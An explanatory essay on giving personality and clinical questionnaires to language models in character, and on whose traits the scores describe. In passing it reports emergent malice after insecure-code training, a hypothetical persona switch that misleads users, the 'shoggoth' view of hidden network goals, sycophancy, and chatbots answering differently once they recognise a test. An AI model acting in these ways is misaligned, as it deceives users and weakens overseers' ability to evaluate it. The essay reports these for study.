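# Whose personality is measured when a language model answers a test in character

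## How a personality test is given to a language model

A personality questionnaire asks people to rate statements about themselves, and psychologists turn the ratings into scores for traits such as agreeableness. In the early 2020s, researchers began to give the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, often after telling the model to play a character. They use the scores to compare models, and sometimes use the models in place of human volunteers in surveys.

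Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, put 50 such statements to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B once for each of 406 fictional characters. Answering as Tony Soprano, the mob boss in the television series *The Sopranos*, the model chose "disagree" for "I sympathize with others' feelings" and added that he had his own problems to worry about. In Add Health, a long-running US survey, only about 1% of respondents (23 of 2,243) disagreed with the same statement.

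Soprano's "disagree" counts toward an agreeableness score, and it is not obvious whose agreeableness that score measures. Soprano is fictional, and Llama produced the answer. But Llama does not behave like him when someone asks it for help with a spreadsheet. Frising and Balcells treat the score as the character's because they wanted a large set of characters with known traits. Other researchers delete the line about the character, run the same questionnaire and report the result as the model's own personality.

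### Items, keys and scores

An inventory is a standard questionnaire made up of short statements, called items, such as "I insult people". Respondents rate each item on the same scale, usually five steps from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The score for a trait is the sum or average of the ratings for all its items. Many of the inventories in this field come from the International Personality Item Pool, a website with over 3,000 items that anyone may copy without asking or paying.

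Most personality research on language models uses the Big Five, which describes personality using five broad traits. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) explains them roughly as follows. Openness is a willingness to try new things and a taste for art and unusual ideas. Conscientiousness is being organized and dependable. Extraversion is how outgoing someone is and how much they draw energy from company. Agreeableness covers compassion and cooperativeness, and neuroticism is a tendency toward anxiety, anger and low mood. Some inventories score neuroticism in reverse and call it emotional stability.

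Moral and clinical questionnaires work much the same way. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much weight a person gives to harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity in moral judgements, with a separate score for each. On the GAD-7, respondents rate how often seven symptoms of anxiety have bothered them in the past two weeks. Each symptom is scored from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 21.

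Some items are reverse-keyed, which means that agreement with them counts against the trait. According to the pool's scoring page, *Converting IPIP Item Responses to Scale Scores*, a rating *r* between 1 and 5 scores *r* on an ordinary item and 6 − *r* on a reverse-keyed item. Soprano's answers are a convenient example of this scoring, because the longer questionnaire that Llama answered contains all four agreeableness items from the Mini-IPIP, a 20-item short form that *The mini-IPIP scales* (2006) introduced.

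| Item | Key | Answer as Soprano | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I sympathize with others' feelings | + | disagree | 2 | 2 |
| I feel others' emotions | + | disagree | 2 | 2 |
| I am not really interested in others | − | disagree | 2 | 4 |
| I am not interested in other people's problems | − | disagree | 2 | 4 |

The total is 12 and the mean is 3.0, the middle of the scale. Without reversing the last two items, the mean would be 2.0. All ten agreeableness items in the longer questionnaire total 27, for a lower mean of 2.7, partly because Soprano strongly agrees that he insults people.

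A middling score is a little odd for a character who has people killed. A respondent who ticked "disagree" on every line without reading would get the same score, because the keys are balanced and the answers cancel out. Llama did not quite do that, since two of its ten answers were on the "agree" side. But the comments that came with the ratings describe him differently. In one, Soprano is "not exactly overflowing with sympathy", and in another he offers people with problems "a sympathetic ear". The difference could come from a good reading of an ambivalent character, or from a chatbot's tendency to make a brutal character more polite.

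### The trait behind the answers

Psychologists take the ratings as signs of a latent trait, a quantity that nobody can observe directly and that pushes the answers to many different items up or down together. In the simplest version, the scored answer to item *i* is

$$x_i = a_i + \lambda_i\theta + e_i$$

where $\theta$ is the respondent's level of the trait, $a_i$ is the item's own baseline, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the item responds to the trait, and $e_i$ is everything else, from a passing mood to a misread word. Averaging over items lets much of the $e_i$ cancel.

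Reliability is the consistency of a test's results. One way to check it is to test the same people twice. For the four agreeableness items above, the pool's page *Items in the Mini-IPIP6* gives a correlation of 0.62 between scores a year apart. Another is internal consistency, the degree to which items for one trait rise and fall together across respondents. The usual figure for it is Cronbach's alpha,

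$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

for *k* items, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item *i* across respondents and $\sigma_T^2$ the variance of their total scores. It comes close to 1 when the items move together. The Mini-IPIP's short scales reach about 0.60 or better in people.

Validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) check whether scores agree with another test of the same trait, whether they do not simply follow tests of other traits, and whether they relate to the outcomes that the trait predicts in people. A test can be reliable without being valid. Huang and colleagues, who found steady Big Five scores in several models, concede that a model might answer consistently but behave in ways that don't match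 its answers.

These definitions don't specify whose $\theta$ the test has estimated, but the answer is obvious when people describe themselves. The instructions on the pool's page *New IPIP 50 item scale* begin "Describe yourself as you generally are now". The woman who reads that line, searches her memory and marks the answer is the same person who later treats her colleagues well or badly. She may flatter herself or lie, but the psychologist is still trying to measure her trait. If an actor filled in the same form as Tony Soprano, no psychologist would treat the result as a measure of the actor's own personality. A prompt that begins "You are Tony Soprano" puts a language model in something like the actor's position, though researchers disagree about what, if anything, corresponds to the actor.

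### From network to assistant

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next fragment. It writes by picking one fragment after another. Developers build it in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust the network until it predicts a vast body of text well. The resulting base model will continue almost any document, including a mob boss's dialogue. Frising and Balcells rely on this stage when they assume that Llama has detailed knowledge of their 406 characters. In post-training, developers train the network further on example answers and on people's preferences between answers, until it replies as a helpful assistant. A post-trained model's assistant persona is the character it plays when nobody assigns it another.

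Post-training seems to affect inventory scores. *RealBehavior* (2023) tested three early OpenAI models without assigning a character. Mean agreeableness rose from 2.89 to 4.20 on a 120-item inventory and from 3.51 to 4.39 on a 100-item one between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, when OpenAI added training on human preferences. This is only one comparison, and other things may have changed between the two models. But the rise is consistent with Huang and colleagues' results for four later models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which all had a default agreeableness between 4.07 and 4.30. The researchers attributed the similar profiles to the models' shared role as helpful assistants.

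An assigned persona is the character that a prompt tells the model to play. Developers usually put it in the system prompt, a block of text before the user's messages, though Frising and Balcells put theirs in the user's message. Either way, the network's weights don't change, so Soprano's answers come from weights that post-training has already shaped.

### An in-character test from prompt to score

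The persona text can be as short as a name. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, wrote 275 personas of 50 to 100 words each, with a background, an occupation, a temperament and a way of speaking. Serapio-García and colleagues used 50 short biographical descriptions with little bearing on personality, such as a liking for mushroom ravioli and a job in an animal shelter. By contrast, De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, gave each persona an age, a job, an income and a high, medium or low level of depression before asking it to complete a depression questionnaire. The resulting score partly reflects the level assigned in the prompt. De Duro and colleagues recognized this and left out the assigned level when they later tried to predict the scores, since including it would have amounted to predicting a score from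 a rougher version of the same score.

The model then receives the test items. Serapio-García and colleagues presented items one at a time so that earlier items could not influence later answers, while Huang and colleagues sent shuffled batches of 17 to 27 items. The wording of the question also matters. Frising and Balcells had the model answer "I" statements as the character. Shah and colleagues asked how accurately each statement described the character, which is closer to having a friend fill in the form.

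The prompt then lists the allowed answers as words, letters or numbers. Their format and order can change the result, so a careful tester varies both.

One answer per item is rarely enough. Models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At zero, the model always chooses the most likely word or part of a word. For each temperature above zero, *RealBehavior* asked every item four times and chose the final answer by vote. Serapio-García and colleagues instead varied the prompt, using 1,250 combinations of biography and wording. They also took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, instead of having it write an answer.

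When the model does write a reply, a program has to turn it into a number. The replies in *RealBehavior* include "D) Moderately Accurate." and "A - Very Inaccurate", which a careless script may miss. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) avoids most of this problem by asking only for a machine-readable list of items and ratings. The tester still needs a rule for refusals and answers outside the list, and should set it beforehand, because dropping every refusal can remove exactly the items on which character and assistant clash. The tester then scores each run of each persona using the arithmetic in the Soprano table.

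### The same item without the character

In shortened form, the prompt that produced Soprano's answer looks like this:

```
You are Tony Soprano from The Sopranos.
Indicate your level of agreement with this statement:
"I sympathize with others' feelings."
```

Deleting the first line and asking again gives the no-persona default for the item. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for a whole inventory on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of 2023. They kept the test prompt and put an instruction in front of it to be a named character and to think, behave and talk accordingly. Some of the agreeableness scores, on a scale from 1 to 5:

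| Character in the prompt | Mean | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.13 | 0.38 |
| Mahatma Gandhi | 4.76 | 0.14 |
| Ursula | 4.17 | 0.31 |
| Darth Vader | 2.20 | 0.75 |
| Lord Voldemort | 1.28 | 0.40 |

The runs without a character covered ten languages and the runs with one covered only English, but language made almost no difference to agreeableness. The added instruction therefore moved the score by nearly three points in Voldemort's case, so the character strongly affects whatever these scores measure. Ursula, whom Huang and colleagues list among the villains, scored almost the same as the default. GPT-3.5 may have portrayed her as mild, or it may have kept answering as the assistant, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. The heroes as a group also scored close to the default, which Huang and colleagues tentatively attribute to a positive bias in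 the model.

A prompt that names no character can still affect whose personality the model describes. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) has the model answer "as the current AI model", forbids role-play and allows "N/A" where an item does not sensibly apply to an AI. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* uses a prompt that casts the model as a participant in a personality study and forbids it to mention being an AI, which asks for something close to the answers of an anonymous human volunteer.

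## The possible subjects of a score

Llama's ten agreeableness answers as Tony Soprano average 2.7. That number could describe any of at least six things:

- the assigned character, Soprano, as Llama knows him from its training text
- the assistant persona, whose politeness may have softened the answers
- the post-trained model across all its characters, if Llama makes everyone it plays a little kinder or harsher than other models do
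- the base model, if that tendency was there before Meta trained Llama as an assistant
- the pairing of character, model and setting, meaning Llama's Soprano filling in a questionnaire, who may differ from another model's Soprano and from Llama's own Soprano collecting a debt
- nothing beyond Llama's reactions to the wording of the items

What counts as an error depends on whose personality the tester wants to measure. If Llama plays Tony Soprano and answers too politely for a mob boss, the politeness biases the score as a measure of Soprano, but it is part of what a tester wants to measure when studying how Llama portrays people in general.

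### Role play without a player

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) begins with a simple way to turn a base model into a chatbot. The developer starts the conversation with a hidden text that introduces a dialogue, describes one of the speakers and gives some sample exchanges. The model then continues this text as it would any other document. The most plausible continuation is something the described speaker might say, so the chatbot plays that part. On this account, "You are Tony Soprano" and "You are a helpful assistant" are the same kind of instruction.

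Shanahan and colleagues prefer to compare a chatbot to an improviser rather than an actor, because an actor studies a part in advance. They illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot's answers fit its earlier ones, but if the other player gives up, asks for the object and regenerates the reply several times, the chatbot will sometimes name different objects that fit equally well, because it never settled on one at the start. In the same way, they argue, a model keeps a range of possible characters open, and each new line of dialogue narrows the range.

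A persona prompt can leave a trait unspecified too. Someone who likes mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter, like one of Serapio-García and colleagues' personas, could be gentle or short-tempered. If a model answers fifty items in one conversation, its first few answers may settle which, and the later ones may follow them. The scores would look consistent, but a second run could produce a different personality. Repeating the test in new conversations shows how much of the personality the prompt determines.

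A writer who goes by janus had made a related argument a year earlier in *Simulators* (2022), an essay about GPT-3 and similar models. It distinguishes the simulator, which is the trained network, from the simulacra, which are the characters and scenes in the text that the network generates. The essay compares the simulator to the laws of physics. These laws govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam, but one student can fail and another pass under the same laws, so the result belongs to the student. By analogy, a test score belongs to the character that the prompt set up. janus admits that the analogy is loose, since laws and configurations play different roles in a language model and in the real world.

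Both accounts reject the idea of a player behind the characters. According to janus, saying that a network "wants" to role-play well makes about as much sense as saying that physics wants to move the universe along correctly. Shanahan and colleagues write that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice" of a base model.

I think that rules out only one version of the idea that the model is the subject of a score.

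*Simulators* points out that someone who has guessed the wrong laws of physics can still run simulations, but they will differ systematically from reality. Similarly, a network with a slightly wrong picture of people would distort every character it plays. A model-wide score could measure that distortion without implying that the network has a personality.

Both accounts concern base models. Shanahan and colleagues say they don't know how well the role-play picture applies after further training, and that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down. Llama 3.3 is post-trained, like most models that researchers give inventories to.

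### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the same ideas to post-trained models such as Claude, made by their employer, Anthropic. They propose that a network learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training draws out one of them, the Assistant, and fills in its traits. They are willing to discuss the Assistant's beliefs and preferences, as one might Hamlet's, but are more cautious about the network that generates it.

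Part of their evidence is that models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary coding requests may also start to express a desire to harm people, in conversations that have nothing to do with code. A change of character might explain this where a bad coding habit wouldn't, because someone who slips vulnerabilities into other people's software is probably malicious in other ways. When researchers change the training prompts so that the user explicitly asks for insecure code, writing it becomes a sign of following instructions, and the wider malice doesn't appear.

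If this is right, the assistant persona has coherent traits, and trying to measure them makes some sense. But the persona also borrows heavily from people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. An assistant that agrees with "I feel others' emotions" may be borrowing in the same way.

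How far the assistant's traits explain what the whole system does depends on whether anything else in it has goals. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities without choosing between them.

One view pictures the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster that wears the assistant as a mask. On this view the network has its own goals, perhaps very alien ones, and a personality inventory describes only the mask. The opposite view treats the network as an operating system or a neutral simulation engine, which runs the assistant much as physics runs a person. Any goals belong to the character, so a valid test of the assistant would be a good guide to the system's behaviour.

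On the router view, post-training might also add a simple mechanism that chooses which persona the network plays. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Suppose developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case the system misleads people although neither persona lies. The same switching could spoil a personality inventory, because if different items bring out different personas, the average score doesn't describe any of them.

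Another human-like persona could also exist between the network and the assistant. It may be like an actor. A faithful actor sets personal goals aside while in character and so doesn't affect the score, but an unfaithful one changes the character to serve those goals. The persona may instead be an implied author with a plot in mind. This author might write an assistant that is sincerely helpful at the start of the story and later becomes corrupt, and an inventory given at the start would miss the later change.

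These views are about the assistant, but the question of who is acting also arises when a post-trained model plays Soprano. The network may play him directly, or it may keep playing the assistant, who does an impression of him and may not like being cruel. Llama's middling answers fit both explanations, but they could also mean that Llama can't write him any better.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, expresses confidence that the account captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confidence that it is complete or will hold as post-training grows. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the account's predictions getting worse during 2025, when post-training expanded greatly, but they describe this as an intuition, not a measurement.

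### Why the no-persona default is not the model itself

Deleting "You are Tony Soprano" from a prompt replaces one character with another, because the chat format still marks the next turn as the assistant's, and post-training has taught the network a lot about the assistant's character. A researcher who reports the new score as the model's own personality mistakenly assumes that the network's own personality produces the answers whenever the prompt doesn't assign a character.

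Deleting more of the prompt doesn't bring the output any closer to a self-description by the network. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it produced the rest of a data file in which that sentence might have appeared, instead of a poem. Without the formatting, the model had a different kind of document to continue.

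The default score also changes when developers train the model further, so it can't be a measurement of the base model. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, compared base models with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions, and found that this training appeared to shift Big Five scores toward socially desirable traits. *RealBehavior* reports a rise in agreeableness between two early OpenAI models, which is consistent with that finding.

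The assistant is arguably more than one character among many. Its situation matches the model's real one, with users who ask questions and files to work on, whereas a model playing Tony Soprano does not really live in New Jersey. The assistant's preferences can also affect what the model writes as someone else. In one experiment by Marks and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was completing a user's message and favoured the coin-flip result that would give the assistant a task it likes. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that the main dimension separating characters inside several models seems to run from assistant-like roles to fantastical ones.

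The default is therefore worth measuring, both to describe the assistant persona and as a reference point for detecting that persona in other characters. But it is only one character. Frising and Balcells gave Llama 406 others, and measuring the default alone can't show how Llama affects them.

### Traits that depend on the setting

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, give a definition that leaves out what goes on inside the model. A tester draws prompts, or contexts, from some distribution *d*, the model produces responses with probabilities *p*, and a scoring rule *m* turns the resulting pairs into a score:

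$$c_i \sim d(c), \qquad r_i \sim p(r \mid c_i), \qquad s = m\big((c_0, r_0), \dots, (c_n, r_n)\big)$$

The model has a consistent trait to the extent that *s* varies little from sample to sample. The context includes the line "You are Tony Soprano", the chat format and the wording of the items. Changing any of these changes *d*, and the definition doesn't imply that the score will stay the same.

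Ward and colleagues found that, in some contexts, traits such as truthfulness and harmfulness stayed steady over a conversation. In others, the model mirrored what it had already done in the conversation, and this affected the score.

Some philosophers also place the character in the conversation rather than the network. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation. Keeling and Street (2026) go further in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, arguing that characters with real mental states plausibly emerge between user and model as each predicts the other.

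The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting character is an illusion, because successive replies in one chat may come from different data centres and only the written record connects them. Keeling and Street reply that this matters only if the character has to be inside a particular network. If it exists in the conversation, several networks can sustain it.

A personality test can't settle whether characters have minds, but the disagreement suggests an experiment: switch to a different model halfway through a conversation and check whether the character's scores change. Keeling and Street's standard for a real mental state is that assuming it makes behaviour easier to predict, which is close to what a tester needs from a trait.

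Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. Interactionists, among them Walter Mischel and William Fleeson, hold that behaviour comes from a person's dispositions and the situation together. On this view, a trait shows only in situations and may look different from one to the next. Someone can be talkative at dinner and silent in meetings without having an inconsistent personality, if the pattern repeats.

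Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, tested this idea on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They told the model to be high in one Big Five trait, or gave it no trait, and had it talk to another agent as a chat partner, a salesperson or a customer. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rated the personality that came across in each dialogue. For each trait, they estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from the trait instruction, from the role, and from particular combinations of the two:

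| Rated trait | Trait instruction | Role | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 25% | 42% | 12% |
| Conscientiousness | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| Extraversion | 29% | 25% | 0% |
| Agreeableness | 5% | 8% | 2% |

For neuroticism, 93% of the variation came from the instruction. The role mattered even when the prompt assigned no trait. The model seemed more conscientious in the shop and more open in casual chat.

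A single conscientiousness score would therefore be misleading without its setting, while for extraversion the effects of the instructions and the setting add up. These scores are another model's ratings of the dialogue, not inventory answers. Because GPT-5.2 played every part, the experiment shows how instructions combine with settings but not how characters combine with models.

### The case against reading the scores as personality

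Some researchers use "personality" in a narrow sense. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) defines it as patterns of questionnaire responses and denies that its profiles show human-like traits. This definition is safe, but it gives no reason to expect the patterns outside questionnaires.

The most systematic critique is by Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren’t Human*. They take six features that psychologists commonly expect of a personality trait, look for each in published research on language models, and conclude that none is fully met:

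- *It is an internal factor.* Several studies find that answers to related items fit together, but others find that they change with the format of the test.
- *It is stable over time.* Repeated tests often give similar scores, but the evidence is thin and one study found limited stability.
- *It is consistent across situations.* Scores move with the prompt, the assigned personality and the conversation partner.
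- *It distinguishes individuals.* Most models share one flattering profile, with high agreeableness and conscientiousness and low neuroticism.
- *It affects behaviour.* Personalities assigned by prompt change how models write and take risks, but models' self-reports don't reliably predict their honesty or sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.
- *It describes the individual well.* Items such as "I leave my belongings around" make little sense for a language model.

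Models take on whatever personality a prompt assigns, which Zierahn and colleagues count as evidence against consistency. How much this matters depends on the subject of the score. It is a serious problem for anyone who claims to have measured the network. But for someone measuring characters, Gandhi and Voldemort are two respondents, and a test that gave them the same score would be failing. Similar scores for Soprano from different models would likewise be a good result. An interactionist would also let scores vary with the situation, as long as they vary in a repeatable way.

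The objections about behaviour and the items are harder to avoid. The items suit Soprano better than they suit an assistant, because he has belongings to leave around. But his score is still of little use if it doesn't predict what the model does as Soprano.

The group's later study, *Personality Without Persons?*, gave an inventory to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. Four of the five traits were almost impossible to tell apart, with correlations of at least 0.92. A model's "conscientiousness" and "agreeableness" scores may therefore both measure how favourably it describes itself. This is strong evidence against ranking models by their Big Five scores, but it doesn't show what happens when the same models play a few hundred different characters.

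Other critics focus on the test itself. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* warns that a test valid for people may not be valid for models, and Zierahn and colleagues cite evidence that answers relate to traits differently in people and models. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) concludes that models are highly sensitive to how a question is put and have trouble grasping what the items mean.

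Huang and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 are hard to reconcile with the most extreme form of this view, that scores reflect only wording. Changing the character from Gandhi to Voldemort lowered agreeableness by about three and a half points, far more than either character's score varied across prompts. A sceptic can reply that a character's name is also wording, and that "Voldemort" merely makes certain answers more likely. But if the name has this effect across many differently worded items, and on behaviour too, little disagreement remains.

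### What each subject predicts

The six candidates predict different things when a tester changes one part of the test and keeps the rest the same.

If the score describes Soprano, replacing him with Gandhi should change it a lot, but replacing Llama with another model that knows *The Sopranos* should hardly change it. If the score describes the assistant persona, changing the character should make little difference, and changing the model should shift the score to the new model's default.

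The tester needs several characters to detect a model-wide tendency. Suppose a second model's Soprano scores 3.2, half a point above Llama's. If its Gandhi and Darth Vader also score about half a point higher, the scores probably reflect a general difference between the models. If its Gandhi scores the same and its Vader scores lower, the half point is specific to that model playing Soprano. A tendency that comes from the base model should already be present before post-training, and other models built on the same base should share it.

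| Subject of the score | Change the character | Change the model | Reword the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned character | Score moves to the new character's level | Little change, if both models know the character | Little change |
| Assistant persona | Score stays near the no-persona default | Score moves to the new model's default | Little change |
| Post-trained model across its characters | Scores move, but the model's general tendency remains | All characters shift by a similar amount | The tendency remains |
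| Base model | As above, and also before post-training | Models with the same base share the tendency | The tendency remains |
| Pairing of character, model and setting | Size of the change depends on the model | Size of the change depends on the character | Little change, unless the new wording alters the setting |
| Wording only | No pattern that survives rewording | No pattern that survives rewording | Changes as large as those between characters |

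Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. The four later models that Huang and colleagues tested had nearly the same default agreeableness, so if two of them gave Ursula the same near-default score, both might be answering as the assistant. A better test would use a character whose expected score is far from the default.

The ends of the scale can also create a false pairing effect. GPT-3.5's Voldemort scores 1.28 on a scale with a minimum of 1, so a harsher model could lower his score by at most 0.28, even if it lowered every other character's by half a point. Characters near the middle of the scale give a fairer comparison.

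A score can also have more than one subject. When GPT-3.5 played Darth Vader, it scored nearly two points below its default, which must be largely due to the character. But the Vader score varied about twice as much across prompts as the default score did, so the prompt affected it too.

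## Giving the test so that its subject can be identified

Replacing the character or the model shows whose trait a score describes only if everything else about the test stays the same. Several of the things to hold fixed seem clerical, such as the number of items in a prompt or the rule for refusals, but some of them change who is answering.

### Who "you" is

Huang and colleagues collected five instructions from earlier studies. One contains the phrase "characteristics that may or may not apply to you". In another, the respondent reads descriptions of some people and judges how much each of them is like "you". None of the five specifies who "you" is, so a post-trained model could answer as the assistant persona, as a typical person, or as the sort of person who fills in such forms in its training text.

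In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and varied whom the prompt asked the model to answer as. In one condition, the prompt did not specify who was answering. In another, it told the model to answer as a typical human and not as an AI. In the last, it told the model to answer as itself, using whatever in its own functioning corresponds to a human experience.

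With the respondent left open, a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models across all 45 questionnaires, which cover subjects as far apart as empathy, mindfulness and the need for firm answers. Plisiecki and colleagues suspected that the models differed partly in how readily they claim to have experiences. If so, they should disagree less when all of them answer for a typical human. For each item *i*, the researchers computed

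$$\pi_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_m\big(x_{mi}^{(N)}\big)}{\operatorname{Var}_m\big(x_{mi}^{(H)}\big)}$$

where $x_{mi}$ is model *m*'s answer, *N* marks the open condition and *H* the human one. A ratio above 1 means that the models disagreed more when the prompt didn't name a respondent. Items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy had some of the highest ratios, though so did items about persistence and appearance. A score built from the items with ratios above 1 correlated at 0.864 with the shared dimension.

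The dimension also reflects how flattering an item is, since items that make the respondent look good tended toward the opposite end from items about inner life. Six properties that human raters judged, including these two, accounted for only 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the dimension.

Two models may get different empathy scores because one answers as a person would and the other as software without feelings. The tester can remove this ambiguity by stating who should answer. For a character, the instruction can be "Answer as Tony Soprano would describe himself". For the assistant persona, the tester can ask the model to answer as the AI system it is and let it mark items that don't apply. Answers given as a typical human show the model's picture of people, and the tester shouldn't report them as the model's own profile.

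### A chatbot as a therapy client

Even an instruction that names the model can leave the respondent unsettled. Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, interviewed the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini under a protocol they call PsAIch. In one of their experiments, each of 100 sessions had thirteen open questions, two unrelated tasks and then the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire, one item at a time. The questions were the same throughout, and every prompt called the model by its product name. Only the relationship with the interviewer changed:

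| Frame | Role in the prompt | Mean GAD-7 (0 to 21) | Sessions in the moderate or severe range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm therapy | client of a supportive therapist | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy | client who restates each answer in a more balanced way | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral interview | respondent to an interviewer | 0.04 | 0% |
| Boundary | client who should say so if claiming feelings would mislead | 0.00 | 0% |

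The ranges are those used for people, where a score of 10 or more counts as moderate. ChatGPT "as the client" and ChatGPT "as the respondent" come from the same product, so a reader who saw only one of the scores would get the wrong idea of both. The items also refer to the last two weeks, but the researchers had opened a new chat with memory switched off, so there was no two-week period for the answers to describe.

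The obvious explanation is that the therapy frame creates a role. Language models are trained on many accounts of anxious clients, and a prompt that sets up a therapist and a client calls for one. Khadangi and colleagues think the answers reflect a more stable conflict, between being useful and being judged and constrained, to which the models keep returning. They argue that the frame affects only whether the models describe this conflict in emotional or technical language. Their four experiments produced 525 sessions and 7,600 coded records, in which they counted eleven themes, such as training, shame, fear of replacement and worth that depends on being useful. In an earlier round, Gemini had compared its pre-training to "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once".

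Their main evidence against a character that builds up during the conversation comes from 200 sessions. In half of these, the interviewer asked every question in a new chat, so the model had no access to its earlier answers. The total number of themes hardly differed between the two conditions (*g* = 0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41, where *g* is the difference between the means in standard deviations). First answers contained 2.33 themes on average in both conditions. Themes then became more frequent over a continuous conversation and less frequent over the series of new chats.

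So the models didn't need a long conversation to start talking this way. But every new chat repeated the frame, so we can't tell from the small difference whether the frame created the role. The same experiment included a better comparison for that purpose, between therapy and an interview for a memoir or a profile article. Therapy raised the number of themes by *g* = 0.50 overall and by 1.32 for ChatGPT.

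Other results support a stable theme more directly. When the prompt required the third person and unemotional language, shame disappeared from all 175 answers, but training still came up in 60% of them. Replacing the therapist with an evaluator doing a performance review didn't reduce the themes, and Grok produced considerably more of them. In another experiment, the interviewer interrupted after the fifth question with a "corrected" summary saying that the client sees its history in technical terms and feels no shame or fear. There was no detectable drop in the themes afterwards, but Khadangi and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may have sustained them by mentioning punishment and replacement.

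This evidence is limited because the prompts ask for much of what the researchers then count. The boundary prompt tells the model to describe its functional constraints and how its developers designed it to behave, and both constraints and training are on the list of themes. The third-person prompt also mentions constraints. The performance review asks what failure modes the model worries about. The open question that drew the most themes, about 4.5 per answer, was "How do you relate to the people who evaluate or rely on you?" A chatbot could hardly answer that accurately without mentioning evaluation.

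The cognitive therapy frame is even more leading. Before the model reaches the first anxiety item, it gives thirteen answers, and after each one the interviewer has it pick out a part that "sounds like a global negative belief" and rephrase it.

Khadangi and colleagues compare the explanations across ten tests and find that a stable theme fits nine. By their own scoring, though, a role-play script fits three and has mixed or undecided support in the other seven, so no test counts against it. The theme also differs little between the three model families. Their profiles have similarities between 0.947 and 0.971 on a measure whose maximum is 1, though Gemini leans toward shame and Grok toward vigilance.

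The two explanations fit different parts of the data. The anxiety scores describe the client that the frame sets up, since the same questions and the same seven items gave about 13 points in one relationship and none in another. The talk of training and evaluation persists across frames, but it may only reflect what an assistant persona knows about its own history.

Assigning ChatGPT a different persona, such as a bookkeeper in therapy, could separate the effects of the client role from those of the assistant. If ChatGPT still expressed anxiety but stopped telling stories about its training, the anxiety would come with the client role and the stories with the assistant. Asking ChatGPT to play the client "as Gemini" would show whether the differences in emphasis depend on the name or the network. Khadangi and colleagues list alternative identities among the experiments still to be done.

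Framing seems to matter less when the prompt describes the respondent in detail. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), models answered depression and anxiety questionnaires as simulated patients, under a clinical or a narrative framing. Scores under the clinical framing were 0.74 points higher for DeepSeek-V3 and about 0.33 points higher for GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, with no detectable difference for GPT-4o mini. The two conditions also used different answer forms, so the framing alone may not explain even these small shifts. The comparison with PsAIch is loose because the models and framings differ, but a patient profile leaves much less about the respondent open to the framing's influence than a product name alone does.

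### One item or the whole questionnaire

Before the 525 sessions, Khadangi and colleagues gave the models over twenty clinical and personality questionnaires in the client role, once with one item per turn and once with the whole questionnaire in a single prompt. The format alone changed several GAD-7 scores from one clinical range to another:

| Product | One item per turn | Whole questionnaire |
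|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Extended Thinking | 12 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, Standard | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast Beta | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 |

On a questionnaire about worry, the score of ChatGPT with Extended Thinking fell from the maximum of 80 to the minimum of 16. The researchers connect drops like this with the models recognizing the test. ChatGPT and Grok often identified a complete questionnaire and then gave healthy answers, while Gemini often identified it but still reported symptoms.

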